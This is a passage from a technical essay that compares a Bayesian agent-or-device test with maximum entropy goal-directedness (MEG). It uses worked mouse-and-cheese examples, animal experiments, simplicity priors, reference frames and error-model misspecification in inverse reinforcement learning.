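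This seems the right result for MEG, since nothing a mouse does in a grid without cheese could be evidence that it wants cheese. The objection is more damaging to the agent-or-device test. If both moves are tied for best, the agent description gives each a probability of one half and leaves nothing to estimate. (The printed formula still reserves probability ε for worse moves. There are none here, so an observer has to remove ε for the probabilities to add up to one.) If a mouse goes left five times in ten, the likelihood of its choices is 1/1,024 under the agent description and 1/2,772 under the device description, so the test gives a probability of 0.73 that the mouse is an agent. With a hundred choices split evenly, the probability is 0.89.

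Under the test, this mouse would therefore count as wanting something that isn't there. An observer can prevent this by leaving out goals the system cannot affect, or by adding chance as a third hypothesis.

### Mistakes that cost more

Two more mice show the effect of the error models. In five of ten trials the piece of cheese is small and worth 1, and in the other five it is large and worth 5. Missing is always worth 0. One mouse misses only two small pieces, and the other misses only two large ones.

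An ε-greedy agent is as likely to miss a large piece of cheese as a small one, so both mice have an agent likelihood of 1/495. The device formula also ignores the value of the cheese, so the posteriors are identical if the two records are otherwise mirror images. But MEG is 0.34 nats per choice for the mouse that misses small pieces and only 0.04 for the one that misses large pieces, because a soft-optimal mouse would hardly ever miss the large pieces unless it were close to choosing at random.

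Real animals seem to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a stream of clicks or flashes was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. A correct answer earned 24 microlitres of water, on the right for fast streams and on the left for slow ones. The rats made some errors even on the easiest streams.

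The researchers then changed the reward on the right. When they raised it to 36 microlitres, three rats made fewer errors on the fastest streams, and when they cut it to 16, three other rats made more. Errors on the slowest streams did not change in either group. In another version, a wrong answer to a fast stream still earned water half the time, and five rats made that mistake more often. A fixed ε predicts none of these changes, so all three results are evidence against it, though the groups are small.

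The rats do not fit a soft-optimal policy with a single β either. Their error rate on easy streams was 0.06 when they could both hear and see the stream, 0.17 when they could only see it and 0.21 when they could only hear it. On separate trials where a light showed which side had the water, they were almost always right, and changing the reward made no difference. Pisupati and colleagues explain this with a β that falls when an animal is less certain what each action is worth, so the animal explores more.

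This matters for mouse B, whose mistakes all came when the cheese was on the right. It may have a habit of going left, as the device description implies, or it may want the cheese equally on both sides but smell it less clearly on the right. The test's agent has the same error rate in every situation, so it cannot represent the second possibility. Known-utility MEG does not depend on where the mistakes occur. If the cheese's side is among the target variables, an unknown-utility search could wrongly attribute the extra errors on the right to a weaker preference there.

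*A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test* (Verharen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of real mice facing a choice like the imaginary one. Twenty-five mice had twelve hours with a bottle of water and a bottle of weak sugar solution. From 13 models, the researchers selected one in which the mouse chooses between the bottles with a soft-optimal rule. When they made the water bitter, 16 mice chose the sugar more often. A fixed ε alone gives no reason to expect this, because the sugar was already the better bottle.

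The mice also moved gradually towards the sugar during the session. In the selected model, this shift is due to learning. A measure that assumes the mouse knows from the start what is in each bottle would count its early visits to the water as mistakes. The general form of the agent-or-device test can include an agent that is still learning about its environment, although the balloon experiments do not use this. MEG instead calculates its soft-optimal policies from the environment's true probabilities.

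Nothing forces an observer to choose one error model. The model in *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* gives each of four actions a probability of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward. Costly mistakes become rare as β rises, but never rarer than ε/4. The paper also observes that noisy perception alone can produce errors that depend on what is at stake, even in a system that always picks the action it takes to be best. The agent-or-device test could use this formula at the price of averaging over a second unknown number. For MEG it would mean giving up the derivation from maximum entropy.

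### A mouse that avoids the cheese

A mouse that goes away from the cheese on all ten trials gets the same posterior (0.77) and the same MEG (0.69) as the perfect mouse. In the test this happens because ε can be anything up to 1, and in MEG because β can be negative.

The symmetry no longer holds when the mouse has more moves. Suppose it can also go up or down, and only one move, towards the cheese, reaches it. A mouse that always makes that move has a posterior of 0.997. One that always runs directly away has a posterior of 0.005, because the agent formula divides ε among three wrong moves, while a reflex predicts the one the mouse makes. If the mouse spreads its wrong moves as evenly as it can, the reflex fits badly too and the posterior is 0.81. The test can therefore classify a mouse that avoids the cheese as an agent if its moves are erratic, but as a device if they are consistent.

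Known-utility MEG gives both avoiders 0.29 nats per choice, compared with 1.39 for the mouse that always gets the cheese. Three of the four moves miss the cheese, so missing it is weak evidence of anything. If the utility function instead measures how close the mouse ends up to the cheese, running directly away is the single worst move, and a mouse that always makes it scores the full 1.39. This change doesn't affect the agent-or-device test, because the best move is still towards the cheese. The test would classify the fleeing mouse as an agent only if "get as far from the cheese as possible" were added as a separate candidate goal, which would raise the posterior to 0.993.

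MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal treatment of seekers and avoiders on the ground that MEG measures how likely a performance is to be an accident. They also suggest an alternative for anyone who disagrees, which is to multiply MEG by the sign of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U].$$

In the two-move example, the mouse that always avoids the cheese then scores −0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of signed scale, where 0 is random performance and negative values indicate "anti-goal-directedness".

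The sign of the score is informative only when the observer has stated the utility function. An unknown-utility search over a class that contains both "get the cheese" and "miss the cheese" would pick whichever gave the positive score, so the avoider would score 0.69 again.

The test could make a similar distinction through its prior. Orseau and colleagues state their formula for any prior over ε, then choose the uniform prior from 0 to 1. If an observer instead caps ε at one half, the posterior after ten choices between two moves is 0.87 for the seeker and 0.003 for the avoider.

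Either change adds an assumption that cannot be inferred from the mouse's behaviour. A mouse that always walks away may dislike cheese and be good at avoiding it, or may want cheese and be perfectly bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any policy can be explained by more than one combination of goal and planning method, even if the observer sees the policy in every environment. A reasonable preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, because it does not distinguish the true combination from others that would lead to very bad decisions. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences, which observation alone cannot provide. One such assumption is that agents do better than chance.

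### Averaging or taking the best fit

The test averages over everything the observer does not know about the agent, while MEG uses the values that fit best. For mouse A, the goal's lead over chance is 1.93 nats with the best-fitting error rate, but only 0.73 nats with the average over all error rates.

The same difference appears when the observer adds a second candidate goal, that of ending up on the left. Mouse A went left on five of its ten trials, so this goal has a likelihood of 1/2,772. Averaging that with the first goal's 1/495 gives 1/840, which lowers the posterior for "agent" from 0.65 to 0.52. Unknown-utility MEG over the same two goals stays at 0.19, because it uses only the higher-scoring goal.

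When one of two moves is best, averaging makes the agent formula give the same total as predicting each choice from the successes and failures before it, so no choice contributes to its own prediction. The device formula does much the same within each context. An observer who fits β to a record uses the same ten choices to set β and to judge the fit, which makes the fit look better than it would on new data.

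### Small samples

Fitting β to the recorded choices biases estimates of MEG upwards. For a mouse that makes ten choices by coin toss, the estimate averages 0.053 nats per choice instead of 0. In 11% of such runs it is at least 0.19, which is mouse A's score. Mouse A's record alone is therefore weak evidence that it does anything other than toss a coin. The bias also affects mice that do pursue the cheese. For one whose true success rate is 80%, the estimate averages 0.25 instead of 0.19, and 11% of runs contain no mistakes and give the maximum, 0.69.

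Fitting β to a coin-tosser's choices gains about half a nat in total, almost regardless of the number of choices. The bias per choice therefore shrinks as the record grows, to about 0.005 nats after a hundred choices. A simple correction is to subtract half a nat from the total, which reduces the coin-tosser's average per choice over ten choices from 0.053 to 0.003 nats.

Each quantity the observer fits adds roughly half a nat to this bias when there is plenty of data. If a utility function gives each square of a 40-square grid its own number, random behaviour could gain up to about 20 nats over the full set of recordings, or about one nat per run if there are 20 runs. The CliffWorld results do not have this bias, because the algorithms took the policies themselves as input.

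The agent-or-device test has the opposite tendency. For the coin-tossing mouse, the agent mixture's log-likelihood over ten choices is on average 0.52 nats below chance, and the fitted model's is almost exactly as far above chance. This near-match is a coincidence of using ten choices, because the penalty for averaging grows slowly with the length of the record.

That caution doesn't protect the verdict in the same way, because the device mixture has its own, larger penalty. Over all possible ten-choice records, a coin-tossing mouse has an average posterior for "agent" of 0.51. The posterior is above one half in about two-thirds of runs, though never above 0.77. An observer who reported only the more probable label would usually call this mouse an agent, while reporting the probability would show that the question was still almost entirely open after ten choices.

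### The differences side by side

| | Agent-or-device test | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | A probability | An amount of evidence, in nats |
| Rival to the goal | A mixture of reaction rules | Uniform chance |
| Mistakes | Equally likely whatever they cost | Less likely the more they cost |
| Unknown competence | Average over every error rate | Best-fitting β |
| Unknown goal | Average over candidates | Highest score among candidates |
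| Effect of a longer record | The posterior itself can keep changing | The estimate settles on a fixed value |
| Mouse A and mouse B | 0.65 and 0.42 | 0.19 for both |
| Perfect mouse, ten choices | 0.77 | 0.69, the maximum |
| Coin-tossing mouse, right half the time on each side, 1,000 choices | 0.93 | 0 |
| Mouse that always avoids the cheese, two moves | Same as the perfect mouse | Same as the perfect mouse, or −0.69 if signed |
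| Cheese the mouse cannot affect | Can still support "agent" | Always 0 |
| Short records | Averaging makes the goal fit worse | Fitting β makes the score too high |

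## How much does the verdict depend on the observer's choices?

A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese in five of ten choices if the cheese is on each side five times. If reaching the cheese is the only candidate goal, the agent-or-device test gives a probability of 0.01 that this mouse is an agent. If going left is the only candidate goal, the probability is 0.77, the same as for a mouse that always finds the cheese. The two calculations use the same record of choices and the same device mixture, and differ only in the observer's list of goals.

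### A goal for every behaviour

An observer can invent a goal like "going left" for any deterministic policy. The utility function

$$U_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

gives 1 for each action the policy π prescribes and 0 for any other. Every policy that departs from π gets less utility, so π is the only optimal policy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give some examples of how empty such goals can be. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

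Goals that reward exactly the observed moves defeat the purpose of the agent-or-device test. Orseau and colleagues treat the 25-step path around a small loop as the prototype of device-like behaviour. If the observer adds a fifth goal that rewards exactly the moves of the loop, the agent mixture's negative log-likelihood falls from 37.48 nats to 4.87, compared with about 18 for the device mixture. The test would then classify the system as an agent, at odds of about half a million to one.

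A utility function that gives 0 to every outcome causes a different problem, because every policy is optimal for it. Including it does no harm to MEG, which is 0 for this function. In the agent-or-device test, however, an agent with this utility function picks uniformly among all its moves, so it fits random behaviour better than anything else in the two mixtures. Adding it to the four balloon goals would change the verdict on the random path from "device" (probability 0.92) to "agent" (probability about 0.8).

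MacDermott and colleagues point out that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid goals that merely copy the behaviour. They say the observer can penalise complicated utility functions or restrict what a utility function may depend on.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

In the most general form of the agent-or-device test, each description has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is its length in bits as a program for some reference computer. This weighting is called the *Solomonoff prior*. Each extra bit halves a description's weight and adds 0.69 nats to its negative log-likelihood. Orseau and colleagues propose this prior for devices and for utility functions, but they gave the four balloons equal weight in their experiments, so the experiments do not test the Solomonoff prior.

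The penalty does count against $U_\pi$, because a utility function that rewards a system's own actions has to contain the whole rule that produces them. For the path in circles, the verdict would return to "device" if the loop goal took 22 bits or more to describe. Specifying one of four moves for each of four squares takes 8 bits. The rest of the description's length depends on how many bits the programming language needs to locate the loop and express the idea of rewarding a move.

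If devices have Solomonoff weights too, agents and devices can imitate each other with few extra bits. An *interpreter* is a program that reads the description of a utility function, works out the best actions and outputs them. An interpreter followed by the description of an agent's utility function is a device that behaves exactly like that agent. Suppose the interpreter takes $K$ bits, including the model of the environment. Every agent then has a matching device with at least $2^{-K}$ times its weight, so the odds in favour of "agent" cannot exceed $2^K$. The posterior can reach at most 0.999 with a 10-bit interpreter and 0.89 with a 3-bit one.

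Orseau and colleagues mention this limit on the cost of describing an agent as a device. A limit in the other direction follows from their definitions, though they do not state it. If the instruction "reward whatever this rule outputs" takes $c$ bits, every deterministic device has a matching agent whose goal is $U_\pi$. That agent loses only $c$ bits of weight and the usual factor of $T+1$ for its unknown error rate. With the devices on the left-hand side restricted to deterministic rules,

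$$\frac{2^{-c}}{T+1} \;\le\; \frac{M_g}{M_d} \;\le\; 2^{K}.$$

The simplicity prior therefore keeps an invented goal from easily producing an "agent" verdict, but it also limits how strongly a real goal can support one. Both limits depend on the reference computer. Orseau and colleagues write that the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes with evidence. This is true of predictions, which eventually become nearly the same for observers with different reference computers, but it need not be true of the choice between "agent" and "device". Once the two mixtures predict equally well, further evidence cannot separate them, and the remaining gap comes from lengths such as $K$ and $c$. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, the length of a description can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two computer languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

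### Counting computation time

To weaken the interpreter, Orseau and colleagues consider the *speed prior*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It resembles the Solomonoff prior but also takes into account how long each program has been running, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. An interpreter has to plan, which takes time, so a device that contains one gets much less weight under the speed prior.

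The speed prior creates the opposite problem. An agent's description contains only its utility function, and the observer works out the best actions separately, so the time this takes reduces the weight of a device that makes the same calculations but not the weight of the agent. Suppose the prior divides a rule's weight by the number of steps the rule takes to run, and one rule takes a million steps. Describing the rule as a device then carries a running-time penalty of 13.8 nats, which the observer can avoid by describing it as an agent whose goal is to follow the rule. Orseau and colleagues recognise that everything may then look like an agent.

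Their suggested fix is to square the agents' weights, from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. They offer it as an example, without deriving the factor of two or testing it in an experiment. It penalises an invented goal that copies a long rule, but the penalty depends on the goal's length and not on the computation that the agent avoids. "Win at Go" is short, so it loses little weight even though planning for it takes enormous computation, while a long list of preferences in a tiny grid loses a great deal despite needing only trivial planning.

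The factor can also change the verdict. On the roundabout path to the blue balloon, the agent mixture led by 11.49 nats. Squaring the weights would cancel a lead of that size for any goal that takes 17 bits or more to describe. Xu and Rivera write the weights as $2^{-\lambda\ell(u)}$ for some constant λ, which makes the factor of two another choice for the observer.

Even the speed prior takes too long to compute exactly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that neither Schmidhuber's version nor their own can be computed in polynomial time. In practice, an observer has to use a much smaller class of descriptions, as in the balloon experiments, and choosing that class is another way of choosing a prior.

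### Leaving out the system's own actions

In MEG, the observer can exclude $U_\pi$ by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables, which are the variables a utility function may depend on. If the actions are among the targets and the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

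Leaving out the actions does not help if the remaining variables reveal them. The table gives scores for three imaginary mice, each with two choices of variables.

| Behaviour | Observer's choice | MEG per decision, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left, out of two moves | Target: whether it gets the cheese | 0 |
| Always goes left, out of two moves | Target: where it finishes | 0.69 |
| Runs around a loop of four open squares | Target: the squares it enters | 0.69 |
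| Runs around a loop of four open squares | Target: each square together with the previous one | 1.39 |
| Picks one of four moves at random | Decision: which of the four moves | 0 |
| Picks one of four moves at random | Decision: towards the cheese or not | 0.13 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score when the target is its final position, because that position shows exactly which move it made. For the loop, a utility function that rewards the four squares equally makes two of the four moves optimal at each square, one forwards and one back, which earns half the maximum score. If the target also includes the previous square, a utility function can reward going around in one direction only. The loop, which is the agent-or-device test's prototype of a device, then gets the maximum score for goal-directedness.

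The verdict also depends on how the observer codes the *decision*. The random mouse goes towards the cheese a quarter of the time, which is chance for four moves. If the observer merges the three wrong moves into one option, chance becomes one half, and the mouse appears to avoid the cheese. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the same change lowers the score from 1.39 to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scores can depend on whether a variable has two values or many, but they do not work out an example.

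Making a target variable finer never lowers its score. A coarse variable such as "cheese or bread" is a function of a finer one such as "cheddar, brie, white bread or brown bread", so the finer one screens it off from the decision. The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals then implies that the finer one scores at least as high. But if the target is so fine that it records every action, the triviality problem returns.

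MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly goal-directed system may also get a misleadingly low score if the observer leaves out a variable that matters. They recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a system with a low score may still have goals.

### Sparse goals

In Markov decision processes, Xu and Rivera treat sparse utility functions, which reward only a few states or transitions, as the simple ones. Their ratio for a policy then becomes

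$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimal for a random sparse utility function})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

To copy a policy, $U_\pi$ must assign a value to an action in every state, so it is far from sparse. But sparsity helps only when a few rewards in the environment affect many decisions. If the mouse makes a single choice and the utility function can depend on which way the mouse moved, sparsity doesn't help. A random utility function is then as likely to favour left as right for each position of the cheese, all four deterministic policies are equally likely, and each scores 1, including "always go left".

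In longer problems, the score did vary with how a policy behaved. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 decision processes with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay where it was, and trained classifiers to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in place. Policies that stayed put less often and reached states with more exits looked more goal-directed.

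That result is more about whether a policy has a goal at all than whether the goal is simple. They also tried to separate policies optimal for sparse utility functions from those optimal for arbitrary ones, but their features and classifiers were not good enough. The structure of the environment also mattered. When they randomised the transition probabilities and drew 10,000 utility functions, no optimal policy appeared more than three times, and the policies were spread roughly evenly. In such an environment, being optimal for some goal hardly distinguishes a policy from a random one.

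### Simplicity cannot separate goals from mistakes

So far, simplicity has applied to the goal alone. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to the goal and the *planner* together, where a planner is any function that turns a utility function into a policy. The planner contains all of a system's rationality and all its biases. A pair is compatible with a policy if the planner, given the utility function, produces that policy. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the compatible pairs include:

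- a planner that picks the best immediate action, with the utility function $U_\pi$
- a planner that picks the worst immediate action, with $-U_\pi$
- a planner that ignores its utility function and always outputs π, with a utility of 0 for everything.

Applying a compatible pair's planner to its utility function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the list takes only a few more instructions than the policy, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair, so that a rational mouse that likes cheese becomes an anti-rational mouse that dislikes it, also adds almost nothing to the length.

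These results assume a computer language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a person would find sensible is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people has to include the size of this bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of their behaviour that mentions no preferences doesn't have to separate preference from bias.

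Choosing the wrong pair can lead to large losses in practice. Suppose someone wants to help a person but knows only that person's policy. Whatever the helper does, some utility function compatible with the person's policy makes the loss at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and any utility function.

The agent-or-device test allows only ε-greedy planners, and MEG allows only soft-optimal ones. Armstrong and Mindermann would call each restriction a *normative assumption*, a belief about what counts as approximately rational. Because only one number in the planner can vary, a goal can fail to predict what a system does, so their theorem does not make the scores meaningless.

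Parts of the problem remain. The pair with $U_\pi$ uses a perfectly rational planner, so the observer still has to exclude it through the prior or the target variables. The reversed pair remains as long as ε can reach 1 or β can be negative. The planner that ignores its utility function is missing from the agent mixture, but it counts as a device in the test. The test therefore compares two of the explanations that, by the theorem, simplicity cannot rank reliably, and its ranking depends on the choice of classes and weights.

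The theorem is a stronger objection to reading the best-fitting utility function as what the system wants. If the target variables included the digits of a social security number, that function could represent the bias in people's bids as a preference for paying more when the digits are high. It might predict the bids well and still be wrong about what people care about.

### Black holes, brands of cheese and a second mouse

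Rajcic and Søgaard use thought experiments to argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They conclude from one of these, the grid without cheese, that MEG's definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. The definition implies the opposite, since every policy scores 0 in that grid. A stone that cannot move and craves cheese also scores 0, because a system with only one possible action can score at most ln 1, which is 0.

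Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. For the goal of reaching the black hole, MEG is 0 because all policies have equal expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard say the answer depends on how the observer formalises the situation. They base this on MacDermott and colleagues' proof that MEG is 0 when a system cannot affect a utility function, which requires a causal graph with no path from the decision to the utility. A graph might have an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate even though every move leads to the same fate, but the definition of MEG gives 0 with or without that arrow. The answer does depend on which variables the observer chooses. If the observer made the route a target, a mouse that always enters from the left would score 0.69.

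The point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, a particular brand, or just an end to its hunger, and an observer can't easily tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition. MEG gives a partial answer when the available choices differ on that condition. Suppose a mouse chooses among cheddar, brie, white bread and brown bread. If it always takes the cheddar, it scores 0.69 for "cheese or bread" and 1.39 for the exact food, because the finer description predicts its choices better. If it takes cheddar and brie equally often, it scores 0.69 for both, because the finer description doesn't improve the prediction.

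If the only cheese on offer is cheddar, an observer cannot tell from any score whether the mouse wants cheddar in particular or cheese in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about beliefs, arguing that many similar attributions may produce the same predictions in the situations an observer cares about, and that there may be no fact about which one the system really has. It concludes that this limits how specific an observer can be but doesn't make beliefs meaningless. The same seems true of goals. An observer who cannot tell whether the mouse wants cheddar or any cheese may still have strong evidence that its goal isn't bread.

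The last example has two mice in a grid with one piece of cheese. Each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they move simultaneously. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a causal graph in which each decision affects the other, which creates a cycle that the mathematics of such graphs does not allow. They argue that the known ways to avoid the cycle require solving a game between the mice, and that the computation needed grows exponentially.

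The cycle comes from a set-up in which each mouse sees the decision the other is making at the same moment, which is impossible. If each sees the other's *previous* move, the graph has no cycle. An observer can also score one mouse without solving the game. MEG depends on how well that mouse would do under different policies, and the observer can treat the other mouse's policy as part of the environment. Two mice on a grid of 40 squares have 1,600 combinations of positions, which is few enough to compute with.

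This makes the score depend on the other mouse's behavior. Suppose there are two equal pieces of cheese, one on the left and one on the right, and a mouse eats only if its rival goes to the other piece. If the rival always goes left, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69. If the rival tosses a coin, the same mouse scores 0, because going left would have done just as well. Treating the rival as fixed also fails if the rival learns and would have adopted a different policy in response to the first mouse's. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this becomes difficult when animals or AI systems adapt to one another.

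### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in light of those goals. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice the observer has to make. A *reference frame* is the set of these choices, and any measurement of agency is relative to one.

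The boundary between system and environment affects MEG even for a mouse with two moves. Suppose the mouse's brain always picks the move towards the cheese, but a faulty leg reverses the move 20% of the time. If the leg is part of the system, the system succeeds 80% of the time and its MEG is 0.19. If the leg is part of the environment, the system always makes the best choice available and its MEG is 0.69. Abel and colleagues mention a similar choice for learning algorithms, where the observer can include or exclude the random number generator. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues counted the wind as part of the environment. If they had counted it as part of the system, the optimal policy would have scored lower.

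To identify the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on a causal method for finding agents from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023). The method's answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the method because it can find an agent in one version of a model and none in an equivalent version with different labels. MEG gives both versions the same score, but the observer still has to specify the decisions and the targets.

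The condition about goals raises the triviality problem again, and Abel and colleagues say that an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. The condition about adapting has no clear counterpart in MEG. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left scores the maximum of 0.69, even though its behaviour never changes. An observer who requires agents to adapt would need a criterion other than MEG to conclude that this mouse is not an agent.

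Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they show only that more than one frame is plausible for most systems, not that all frames are equally good. They describe their case as purely philosophical, leave a formal proof for later, and don't settle how to choose a frame. They raise the possibility of preferring the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. The two measures could help with that choice if observers used them to compare sets of variables as well as systems.

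### Is dependence on the observer a defect?

Orseau and colleagues intended their definition to be relative, and their paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency". They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. A person who knows the wall-following rule has less use for the idea that the system wants to avoid walls. The posterior is supposed to reflect such differences between observers.

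Observers still cannot conclude whatever they like, because two people who agree on the boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and the priors must get the same score from the same behaviour. This is close to Dennett's view that there is a fact about how well the stance works, even though the observer chooses whether to adopt it. People also seem to share many of these choices already. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about others' preferences and irrationality, and infer that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

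Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would avoid these choices. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside in general, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and other methods examine a network's activity instead of its weights. But an observer who did find a goal inside a network would still have to decide how finely to describe it.

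A more serious difficulty is that observers often cannot convert a score from one set of choices to another. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another. MEG has only a few such conversion rules. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and adding candidate goals or making the targets finer never lowers it. No general rule covers moving the boundary or merging several actions into one. In the agent-or-device test, changing the prior can move the verdict in either direction.

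The observer's choices matter less when the aim is to predict a single system, because the observer can try several sets of variables and keep whichever predicts new behaviour best. Rajcic and Søgaard accept goal-directedness measures as predictive tools of this kind, provided users state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Comparing two systems requires the same boundary, coding and targets for both. A developer who wanted a low score for governance purposes might get one by leaving out a single target variable, so someone else would have to choose the variables, preferably before seeing how the system behaves.

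## Do the models predict behaviour in new situations?

Saying that a goal predicts behaviour can mean several things. A model *fits* a record if it gives a high probability to the actions the observer used to choose or adjust it. It *forecasts* if it gives a high probability to later actions in the same setting. It *transfers* if its forecasts stay good after the setting changes, for instance when someone moves the cheese or blocks a corridor. Saying that a mouse wants the cheese is appealing largely because it covers trials nobody has run, which makes it a claim about transfer. Neither measure tests transfer unless the observer changes the setting.

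### What each measure rewards

The agent-or-device test rewards forecasting, because the likelihood of a record is a product of one-step forecasts:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid \text{earlier actions, inputs so far}).$$

Suppose a mouse has reached the cheese on all ten trials, five on each side. The probability that it succeeds again is 11/12 under the agent description and 6/7 under the device description. Orseau and colleagues also combine the two descriptions into a mixture, which here gives a probability of 0.90.

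The two forecasts are close because the next trial is familiar. If the experimenter turns the grid by 90 degrees, the cheese is above or below the mouse, and the mouse can only move up or down. The reaction rules have no counts for these contexts, so the device description gives each move a probability of 1/2. The agent description still gives 11/12 to a move towards the cheese. One success in the turned grid would raise the posterior for "agent" from 0.77 to 0.86, and one failure would lower it to 0.35. In the original grid, it would take eleven more successes to reach 0.86.

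The test can favour a description that predicts behaviour in new settings if the recorded behaviour includes such settings. In the balloon experiments, the walls and balloons stayed in the same places, so the posteriors reflect only how well each description predicted moves on one map.

MEG scores a fitted model on the distribution of situations the system itself produces. If the observer knows the policy, the score covers every run the policy could produce in that setting, so a model that fits well also predicts new runs there well. If the observer has only recordings and uses all of them to choose β, the score measures only how well the model fits those recordings. To measure prediction, the observer can choose β on some runs and score the model on others.

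The difference matters most for short records. The mouse with an 80% success rate makes no mistakes in about 11% of ten-trial records. The best-fitting β is then infinite, so the model gives a mistake on the next trial a probability of zero, when the true probability is 1/5. After the same record, the test's agent formula gives a probability of 1/12.

### Forecasting people and animals

Research on people and animals tests different kinds of prediction. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled people's judgements about the goals of others. A model can match these judgements well without forecasting what the observed person or figure will do next. Ziebart and colleagues' work on drivers' routes is more relevant here because it models the drivers' own choices. Predicting which way drivers will go when a bridge closes requires transfer to a new situation,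 which forecasting another trip on the same roads does not.

The rats that judged clicks and flashes provide a small test of transfer, because the researchers changed the reward on one side. A soft-optimal model correctly predicts the direction in which errors changed, whereas an ε-greedy model fitted beforehand would have predicted no change. The same is true of the mice whose water the researchers made bitter. A stricter test would fix β before the change and then check both the size and direction of the change in behaviour.

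Researchers don't expect a one-parameter error model to describe people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that human data differ observably from data generated from the standard models. They then ask how wrong an observer's error model can be before the observer infers the wrong utility function.

### When the error model is wrong

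Skalse and Abate treat an error model as a function that turns a utility function into a policy. The system uses one such function and the observer assumes another. The observer then infers a utility function that would have produced the observed policy if the assumption were true. The inference succeeds by a lenient standard if the inferred and true utility functions have the same optimal policies, and by a strict standard only if they rank all policies in the same order.

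They study three error models. The first assumes that the system always acts optimally. The second, the maximum causal entropy model, gives the soft-optimal policies used in MEG. The third, the *Boltzmann-rational* model, has the same exponential form as a soft-optimal policy, but it values each action as if the system would act perfectly from then on.

| Observer assumes the system is | Errors tolerated under the lenient standard | Errors tolerated under the strict standard |
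|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any model in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most probable | A wrong β only |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong β only |

The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models are identical for a single decision, but their predictions can differ for a sequence of decisions. Suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms and then makes one more move. In the first room, both moves lead to cheese worth 1. In the second, one move leads to cheese worth 1.1 and the other to nothing. With β at 2, a Boltzmann-rational mouse enters the first room 45% of the time, because the best cheese is in the second. A soft-optimal mouse enters the first room 60% of the time, because both moves there lead to cheese.

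*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that this kind of preference may make the causal entropy model a plausible account of bounded rationality. It also explains why an observer who assumes the mouse is Boltzmann-rational would misinterpret a soft-optimal mouse, wrongly concluding that the first room is the better choice for a mouse that makes no mistakes.

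An ε-greedy system with four moves meets the lenient condition in the table whenever ε is below 1/4. A Boltzmann-rational observer would therefore identify its best moves correctly, but could still be badly wrong about how it ranks the others. In the single decision near a cliff, the utility function that best fit the ε-greedy system with ε at 0.1 ranked the cliff no lower than either of two small detours. That function had an MEG of 0.95 nats, compared with 0.26 for the true payoffs.

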